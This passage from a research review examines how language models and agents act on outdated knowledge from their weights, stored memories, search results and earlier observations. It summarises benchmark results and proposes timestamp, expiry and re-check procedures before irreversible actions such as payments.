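A model with a page in its input may have to choose between the page and what it learned in training. *EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested this choice in 15 models, using facts about countries, companies, athletes and organisations. Each question gave a date and came with a paragraph about the same subject from the wrong period. One test paired questions about the past with paragraphs describing the present, and the other paired questions about the end of 2024 with out-of-date paragraphs.

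The team compared five models' scores on the same questions with and without the paragraph. A paragraph that was too new lowered the scores by 48% on average, and one that was too old lowered them by 18%. The van page is closer to the second case. The smaller drop is encouraging, but it may be partly because the models knew fewer of the latest answers to begin with.

Removing the dates from the paragraph made models more likely to copy from it. In the test with paragraphs that were too new, these are the percentages of answers that came from the paragraph:

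| Model | Paragraph with dates | Paragraph without dates |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.0 | 21.3 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64.2 | 88.2 |
| Phi-4 | 77.8 | 86.2 |

Text extraction that discards dates can therefore do harm both when a developer trains on the text and when a retrieval system gives it to a trained model. The models discussed here are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones that reason before answering may compare dates more carefully.

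A document from after the cutoff should usually override a model's memory, so relying more on memory isn't a general solution. Gemini 3 relied on it too heavily when it rejected real news. A more useful test is to compare the document's age with how long the fact lasts. By the formula above, a three-week-old page has a 0.99 probability of still being right about an office-holder, but only a 0.05 probability of being right about a price that lasts a week. A single age limit for all search results would therefore be either too strict for office-holders or too loose for prices.

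Zhang and Choi tried a version of this. They took answers from a 2018 and a 2021 copy of Wikipedia, lowered the confidence of the older ones according to how long each fact was predicted to stay true, and kept the answer with the higher confidence. This got 19.3% of answers right, about the same as the 19.6% from always using the newer copy. A better test would be to ask about an officeholder or a price when the newest page is already old, because the choice there isn't simply between an old copy and a complete update of it.

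### Outdated pages next to current ones

Search results usually mix old and new pages. Research on this goes back at least to 2023, when *FreshLLMs* introduced FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers annotators recheck every week, and studied how adding search results to a model's input keeps its answers current. *HoH* (2025) found that outdated passages among the results lowered the accuracy of all three models it tested. They did more harm than having no relevant passage, because they gave the model a wrong answer to repeat.

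Hu and colleagues measured how the harm depends on the kind of page. They gave models a fixed set of documents for each of their 144 questions, always including the ones with the right answer, and varied the rest. They kept the number and length of the misleading documents roughly the same, so the differences come mainly from their content. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Other documents in the input | GPT-5.4 mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
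|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 70.1 |
| Outdated pages | 64.6 | 63.9 |
| Outdated pages and pages that answer a similar question | 55.6 | 61.8 |
| The same, plus old pages with new dates and invented claims | 43.1 | 43.1 |
| The same, with web addresses hidden | 34.0 | 34.7 |

Correctly dated old pages lowered both models' accuracy by only about six points. The models seem to limit the loss by reading the date labels, because accuracy fell by 7.3 points when the team swapped the dates of outdated and correct documents without changing the text. A site that prints today's date above last month's prices could mislead a model in the same way. The table doesn't show how much harm such pages do by themselves, because the team added them together with the invented claims.

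Having the model judge each document before answering raised GPT-5.4 mini's score from 43.1% to 57.6% in the fourth row but lowered it by two or three points in the second and third rows. The extra step is therefore worth including when the sources may be deceptive, but probably not when they only differ in age.

### Does search solve the problem?

Many assistants can now search the web, so old training data arguably hardly matters any more. The best evidence for this comes from the results on the direct questions in *BlindToChange*. At high effort, nearly every setup found at least 96.5% of the deaths, all of which happened after the models' cutoffs. GPT-5.4 with its own search tool also got 92.0% of the indirect requests about deaths right and 93.5% of those about offices. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may well do better.

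These results depend on conditions that many users don't have. The same GPT-5.4 fell to 57.5% on the requests about deaths at low effort, the cheaper setting. Some systems run without search, and others use a poor search tool. On the 144 questions from Hu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored:

| Search tool | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's own | 70.1% |
| None | 48.6% |
| Tavily | 41.0% |
| DuckDuckGo | 36.1% |

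With two of the tools, searching gave worse results than relying on memory, so q was larger than p in the search rule. The open-weight Qwen3.8-27B, by contrast, improved with every tool, from 16.7% without search to between 31.9% and 47.2%. A weak tool therefore does the most harm to a model that already knows a lot.

The 70.1% overstates how often an ordinary user would get a wrong answer. Of the 144 questions, 64 come from a set in which each question was rewritten until leading models consistently failed it. On the 49 questions from FreshQA, GPT-5.4 with its own search tool scored 85.7%. Some of the remaining errors were scoring mistakes, because a few of the benchmark's reference answers had gone out of date.

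Evidence from everyday questions is less precise but supports the same conclusion. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed that a policy or figure had changed. Such errors matter most when people ask about their rights or benefits.

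Search has nearly solved the problem when a user asks a direct question and a strong model has a good search tool and enough reasoning effort. It has helped much less with facts that an answer relies on but the user didn't ask about. An operator can measure the difference with pairs of prompts about a product recently taken off the market, such as "Is this van still on sale?" and "Recommend three electric vans under $45,000". If the model answers the first correctly but still recommends the van in the second, better search results won't help, because the model isn't searching to check whether the van is still on sale.

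Hu and colleagues think that models need specialised tools instead of general web search for facts that change by the minute, such as share prices. The same may be true of the van's price. A direct connection to the dealers' current offers would show the price and when it was valid. Even a fresh copy of an aggregator page often leaves out that time.

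## Agents that act on outdated beliefs

An agent can place an order, overwrite a file or send a message based on an outdated belief before a user can check it, and its later steps build on the result. For example, after ordering an electric van based on an outdated price, it might pay the deposit and cancel the lease on the old van, and correcting the price afterward would not reverse the payment or the cancellation.

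A stale belief is something an agent treats as true now that was true only earlier. It can come from three places:

| Source of the belief | Example | Typical age |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | The van costs $41,200, a price from the training text | Months to years |
| Stored memories, which the agent saved in earlier sessions | The user lives in Seattle | Days to years |
| Observations from earlier in the same task | A price on a page the agent opened an hour ago | Seconds to days |

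Newer training data might correct the van's price, but it can't reveal that the user has moved or that a page has changed in the past hour.

### Old software knowledge in the weights

The best measurements of stale knowledge in the weights come from programming. Programs call functions from shared libraries through an interface, or API. When a library's maintainers replace a function, they usually mark the old one as deprecated, which means it still works but may disappear later. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) explains that training text contains code for many past versions of a library, so models may keep suggesting deprecated functions. Old code also persists because developers eventually replace only 22% of deprecated calls, according to a finding cited in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025).

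Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, cite an earlier study of eight Python libraries in which 25% to 38% of language models' API calls were deprecated. They tested whether telling a model about an API change solves the problem. They collected 270 changes from after December 2023, too late to be in the training data of the 11 models tested, and asked each model to write a short program using each new or changed function.

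When the prompt only described the change, about 75% of the programs tried to use the new interface, and 43% of those ran, so roughly a third of all the programs worked. Adding the full documentation raised the share that ran from 43% to 66%. Prompting the model to reason or check its own code improved this share by about 11%, and the self-check helped more.

Outdated beliefs don't explain all of these failures. Among programs that didn't adopt the change, 16% used the old interface, while 42% left out the function. Many others failed because of wrong parameters, a mistake that any unfamiliar interface can cause. The models were fairly old or small, such as CodeLlama and GPT-4o-mini, so current coding agents probably do better.

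A project may depend on an older version of a library, so the newest interface is not always the right one. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) tests whether models can write code for specific library versions. According to Ashik and colleagues, leading models solved only 48% to 51% of its problems. In one of its case studies, a coding assistant failed even though it could search the web for the right function.

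A coding agent should check which version of a library the project has installed, which takes one command, and then run its code. If the code calls a removed function, the program immediately stops with an error. A deprecated function may still work, so to find one the agent must read the library's warnings or check a list of known replacements.

### Old memories next to new ones

If an agent saves "the van costs $39,500" on Monday and "the van costs $40,600" on Thursday, both memories match a question about the van's price equally well. A search that ranks memories by similarity therefore does not favor the newer one.

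Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, measured this with 892 facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rides for. The results come from 468 of them. When the memory kept every version and ranked them by similarity, an outdated version came first 53% of the time. Murshed then gave the top five memories to a language model and asked for the current fact. These are the results for Qwen2.5 14B:

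| Memory method | Current version ranked first | Correct answers without dates | Correct answers with dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything, rank by similarity | 46.4% | 55.8% | 95.9% |
| The same, but put the newer of the top two first | 92.5% | 32.9% | 95.7% |
| Overwrite the old version | 97.2% | 97.9% | 97.9% |

Putting the newer memory first doubled the ranking score but lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy by 22.9 points, because the old version was still in the input. GLM-4.6 improved slightly, from 61.1% to 67.7%. Order also affected Qwen2.5's accuracy, which the same method raised by 13.9 points when Murshed reversed the five memories so that the newest came last.

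Showing the year next to each memory nearly solved the problem and adds only a few tokens. It requires correct dates, though, and a year would not distinguish Monday's van price from Thursday's.

Overwriting cuts storage from 995 memories to 467, but the software must detect when two statements describe the same fact. The version in the table matches only exact names, so its ranking score fell from 97.2% to 16.9% when later statements used a short form, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". Approximate name matching scored 71.4%, or 83.1% when also applied to the question, and it needs no model calls.

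Murshed also tested existing memory systems on 150 of the facts. Graphiti marks old statements as invalid, but its default search doesn't use those marks, so it ranked the current version first only 34.7% of the time. Using the marks raised this to 83.3%.

Murshed's version of another method, ERASE, calls a model for every new statement to decide whether to keep, rewrite or delete each of the five nearest memories. With GLM-4.6 making these decisions, 98.0% of the final answers were correct. With Qwen2.5, the method also deleted memories about unrelated people, and the search results no longer contained any version of 13.3% of the facts.

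In *StaleBench*, it is hard to tell how much harm comes from the old fact and how much from the extra text. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*. For each of 74 questions, they gave a model four numbered memories and told it that higher numbers replace lower ones. One version had the current fact and three unrelated statements. The other replaced one unrelated statement with the old fact.

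This single replacement reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B from 100% to 44.6% and that of Qwen3 14B from 100% to 87.8%. In all 50 new errors, the model chose the old fact. However, the updates are invented (one claims that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*), and the old fact often matches what the model learned in training, so the experiment may overstate the harm from an old memory alone.

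Retrieving more memories didn't help either. In another test by the same team, increasing the retrieved text from 64 to 512 tokens lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy from 45% to 32%, even though the text always included the current fact.

### Changes that nobody states

A user's remark can make an earlier one obsolete without referring to it. For example, someone who has told an assistant that they cycle to work may later mention a broken leg. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) built 400 such cases and hid each pair of remarks in a conversation history of up to 150,000 tokens. They asked three questions about each case, 1,200 in total.

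In half the cases, both remarks concern the same attribute, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities in Portland. In the other half, a change in one attribute affects another, as with the broken leg and the commute. The table gives accuracy for the two halves in that order. CUPMEM is the team's own memory system.

| Type of question | Example | Gemini 3.1 Pro | CUPMEM |
|---|---|---|---|
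| Asks about the old fact | Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% / 69% | 91% / 89% |
| Assumes the old fact | Since the user cycles every day, can you plan the bike's maintenance? | 30% / 14% | 78% / 75% |
| Depends on the new fact without mentioning it | Can you suggest a commute plan for this week? | 71% / 55% | 32% / 43% |

Gemini had the highest average of any ordinary model, at 55.2%, and GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%. Gemini usually recognised the change when asked directly, but it accepted most questions that assumed nothing had changed. This matters for agents because their instructions often contain such assumptions.

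An agent can retrieve new information and still answer incorrectly. LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems tested, retrieved the new remark for 77.5% of the questions that assumed the old fact, but even then, 99% of the answers were wrong. It kept both remarks because it rarely revised old memories. When it saved a new remark, it found the old one 60.5% of the time but marked only 3.3% of those for an update.

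As soon as new information arrives, CUPMEM has a model check related memories and decide whether to keep each one, replace it, mark it as stale or record that the current state is unknown. This takes extra model calls, but it raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from recognising that old facts no longer held. CUPMEM with GPT-4o-mini did worse than Gemini at making plans that fit the new facts, perhaps because GPT-4o-mini is a weaker model.

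### Observations that expire during a task

A language model runs only when it receives input. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can infer how long it was idle only from timestamps or the amount of text. Without a timestamp, a price from three seconds ago looks the same as one from three hours ago.

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether agents repeat a lookup once enough time has passed. Their test, TicToc, has 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios. In each one, the agent has already used a tool, and the user then asks something that the earlier result could answer. The team gave every conversation three different delays before this last question, which depended on how quickly the facts change:

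| Example | Short delay | Medium delay | Long delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline baggage rules | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Hotel availability | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| Stock orders | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

At least five people judged each case, and the team kept the 3,016 cases with a clear preference for answering directly or calling the tool again. A model's score is

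½ × (share of needed calls it made + share of unneeded calls it avoided),

so a coin toss would score 50%. Of the 18 models, none scored much above 55% without timestamps or above 65% with them. Stating how much time had passed added at most four points.

Timestamps made most models call tools more often, whether or not the call was needed. Longer conversations had the same effect, even when the delays were similar, so the models seem to treat more text as a sign that more time has passed. The Qwen3 models cited a timestamp in their reasoning in fewer than 4% of cases.

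Adding a sentence to the prompt about being aware of elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models. Training five small models on people's preferences produced large gains in all of them. All 18 models are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may score higher.

Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, tested more recent models on tasks in which a fact changed between reading and acting. In one, the agent had to book a clinic appointment on an invented website. After it had seen the location, the software changed the record without announcing it. Claude Opus 5 did 16 such bookings with each of three confirmation pages:

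| Confirmation page | Correct bookings |
|---|---|
| No extra information | 0 of 16 |
| A reminder to verify the location, with a link | 2 of 16 |
| The same, plus the current location | 15 of 16 |

In the other task, the agent approved insurance claims. The correct amount was

min(amount claimed − deductible, current limit).

If someone claims $1,200 with a $200 deductible and the limit drops from $1,000 to $800 during the task, the agent should approve $800, not $1,000. Each model handled ten claims with and without the current policy on the approval page:

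| Model | Without the current policy | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Opus 5 checked the policy on its own but not the clinic's location, possibly because only the insurance instructions contained a hint, a mention of the policy in force at the time of approval. The samples are small, but the clinic results are strong evidence that showing the current value works better than a reminder. When software can look up the value again automatically, it should do so rather than leave that decision to the agent.

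Agents can also miss changes when they have evidence of them. In 36.3% of the relevant runs in *AdaExploreBench* (2026), and 65.6% of those with GPT-6-Luna, agents gave the same description of how their environment worked before and after it changed. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) changed the tools and files available to agents working in a terminal. The agents often encountered signs of the change but failed to identify the cause and revise their approach.

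### News that arrives after the decision

Some decisions take effect hours or days later. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that picks a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40, the grid operator announces a power cut in that district from 19:50. The choice was right when the assistant made it, but the restaurant will have no power by dinner.

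By the same constant-rate formula as in the search rule, the probability that a fact still holds when the agent acts is

e^(−f/d) × e^(−a/d).

Here d is again the fact's average duration, f is the age of the evidence when the agent decides, and a is the time from decision to action. Even with fresh evidence (f = 0), the probability can't exceed e^(−a/d). If the van's price lasts a week on average and the agent pays three days after deciding, that limit is e^(−3/7), or 65%.

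Merimi and colleagues therefore save each decision in a ledger with the time of the action and the last moment the agent can change the decision. When the agent decides, a model also writes three to eight conditions that would spoil the plan, such as a power cut at the substation that supplies the restaurant. A program compares incoming news with these conditions and calls the model again only if it finds a match.

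They tested this on 128 invented decisions, half of which had to change:

| News the model received | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Items matching the decision's text | 78.9% | 60.2% | 55.5% |
| Items matching the text or the conditions | 91.4% | 64.1% | 61.7% |
| Everything published | 91.4% | 56.2% | 56.2% |

Sending everything used about three times as many tokens and didn't help any model more than the conditions did. The models changed at least 90% of decisions when the decisive news reached them. The two weaker models scored low mainly because they also abandoned plans that were still fine.

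### Reported incidents

Individual reports give examples of these errors but don't show how often they happen. In *When asking cursor to add the current date to documents* (2025), a user of the coding tool Cursor reports asking for the current date on 7 October 2025 and getting 27 January 2025. The wrong date spread to several files, a changelog and web pages before the user noticed. The post doesn't establish where the date came from. Another user recommended having the model read the date from the terminal.

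In a more serious case described by Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company links this to one of several outages on its shopping site and says that none of them involved AI-written code. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal document originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone removed the reference before a meeting. The wider pattern is uncertain, but the wiki case is still informative because the AI tool may have read the page only moments before giving its advice, which would have made the old text look current.

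### One purchase, three old prices

An agent has the instruction "Buy the van if it costs less than $40,000." It acts at 10:00 on 6 October 2026. In the three invented cases below, it relies on a different old price:

| Price the agent uses | Real price at 10:00 | Outcome | Check that catches the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $41,200, from its weights | $39,500 | It doesn't buy, although it should | Requiring a time and source for the price |
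| $39,500, from a page cached at 10:00 the day before | $40,600 since 08:00 | It pays $600 more than the limit | An expiry time for prices |
| $39,500, which it read at 09:00 | $40,600 since 09:30 | It pays $600 more than the limit | Reading the price again just before paying |

The first price has no date or page attached, so the agent must look it up. This error is easy to miss because nothing happens, and the user may never learn that the van was cheap enough.

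The cached page has a date, so the software can compare its age with an expiry time. If the acceptable risk that a fact has already changed is r, the expiry time under the constant-rate model is

t = −d × ln(1 − r).

A price that lasts a week on average reaches a 5% risk of being outdated after 8.6 hours. The page is 24 hours old, so it has expired. For someone who holds an office for four years on average, the risk reaches 5% after almost 11 weeks. Some facts need a different rule. A weekly chart expires when the next one comes out, and a record of which library version is installed expires when somebody installs another version.

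The hour-old price reading passes the expiry check, but it would still be outdated in about 0.6% of purchases. Reading the price again just before payment catches most of these cases. If the seller's system allows it, the agent can also include a maximum price in the order, so that the system rejects the order if the price rises above it in the last few seconds.

### A procedure and its costs

An agent's software can combine these checks as follows:

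1. Read the clock at the start of the task and again before each decision that depends on time.
2. Store a time and a source with every belief. For a page, record when its content was last known to be true as well as when the agent read it.
3. Give each kind of fact an expiry time, and look up expired facts before using them.
4. Before a step that the agent can't undo, fetch the facts it depends on and put their current values in the model's input.
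5. If the action comes long after the decision, save conditions that would change it and watch for matching news.

The evidence for these steps is uneven:

| Check | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | One command and a few tokens | Up to 65% in TicToc without extra training |
| Time and source | Perhaps 20 tokens per belief | Showing years raised accuracy from 32.9% to 95.7% in one *StaleBench* test; nobody tested the source label |
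| Expiry time | Almost nothing until a fact expires, then one lookup | None of these experiments tested limits by kind of fact |
| Fresh value before acting | One lookup per fact | 15 of 16 clinic bookings correct, against 2 with a reminder |
| Conditions to watch | One model call to write them, and another if news matches | Raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 50.0% to 91.4% |

Ordinary code should do the expiry calculation. In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to choose actions in tasks such as refreshing an expired cache. It was right 98.9% of the time with timestamps in the prompt and 55.1% without any information about elapsed time, but the team considers code more reliable for simple deadlines and expiry checks. The model is more useful for classifying a new belief as, say, a price or an address, so that the code can apply the right time limit.

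The final check matters most before an agent makes a payment, sends a message or deletes data that has no backup. A coding agent that works on a saved copy of a project can undo most edits, so it needs this check mainly before publishing the code. If a lookup fails just before an irreversible step, the agent should stop or ask the user rather than use the old value, which the lookup was meant to verify.

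### Checking too often

An agent can also spend so much time checking facts that its work stalls. Suppose a task has 200 steps and depends on ten facts. Checking all ten at every step takes 2,000 lookups, or 100 minutes at three seconds each. A search added 4 cents for GPT-5.4 on difficult questions, and at that rate the lookups cost $80. If only four steps are irreversible, checking the facts just before those steps takes 40 lookups, which take two minutes and cost $1.60.

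Some models already call tools too often. In TicToc, Ministral 8B and Llama 3.2 3B called them in nearly every case, even when people preferred a direct answer. For Qwen3 1.7B, 61% of the unneeded calls came after its reasoning had concluded that it should answer directly. Better instructions are unlikely to fix that, but software can. When the agent repeats a lookup, the software can return the saved value with its timestamp, and fetch a new value once the saved one expires. The final check before an irreversible step has to bypass the saved value, or it would only confirm old information.

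More information can also make an agent change a good decision. Merimi and colleagues gave models news that was related to a plan but didn't affect it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept all of these plans, while Qwen3-235B kept 40.6% and Ministral 8B kept 18.8%. Many of the errors were about timing, such as abandoning a dinner because of a power cut that would end before the dinner began. In a separate test, a simple rule that discarded news about changes starting after the planned activity raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 85.3% to 92.0%, though a difference this small could be due to chance.

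An agent can skip many checks by asking whether a change would affect its decision. If a van costs $30,000 and the spending limit is $40,000, an ordinary price change won't matter. If the van costs $39,900, even a small increase could put it over the limit, so the agent should check again just before paying. When a price changes every second, it may change again after each check, so setting a maximum price in the order is a better safeguard.
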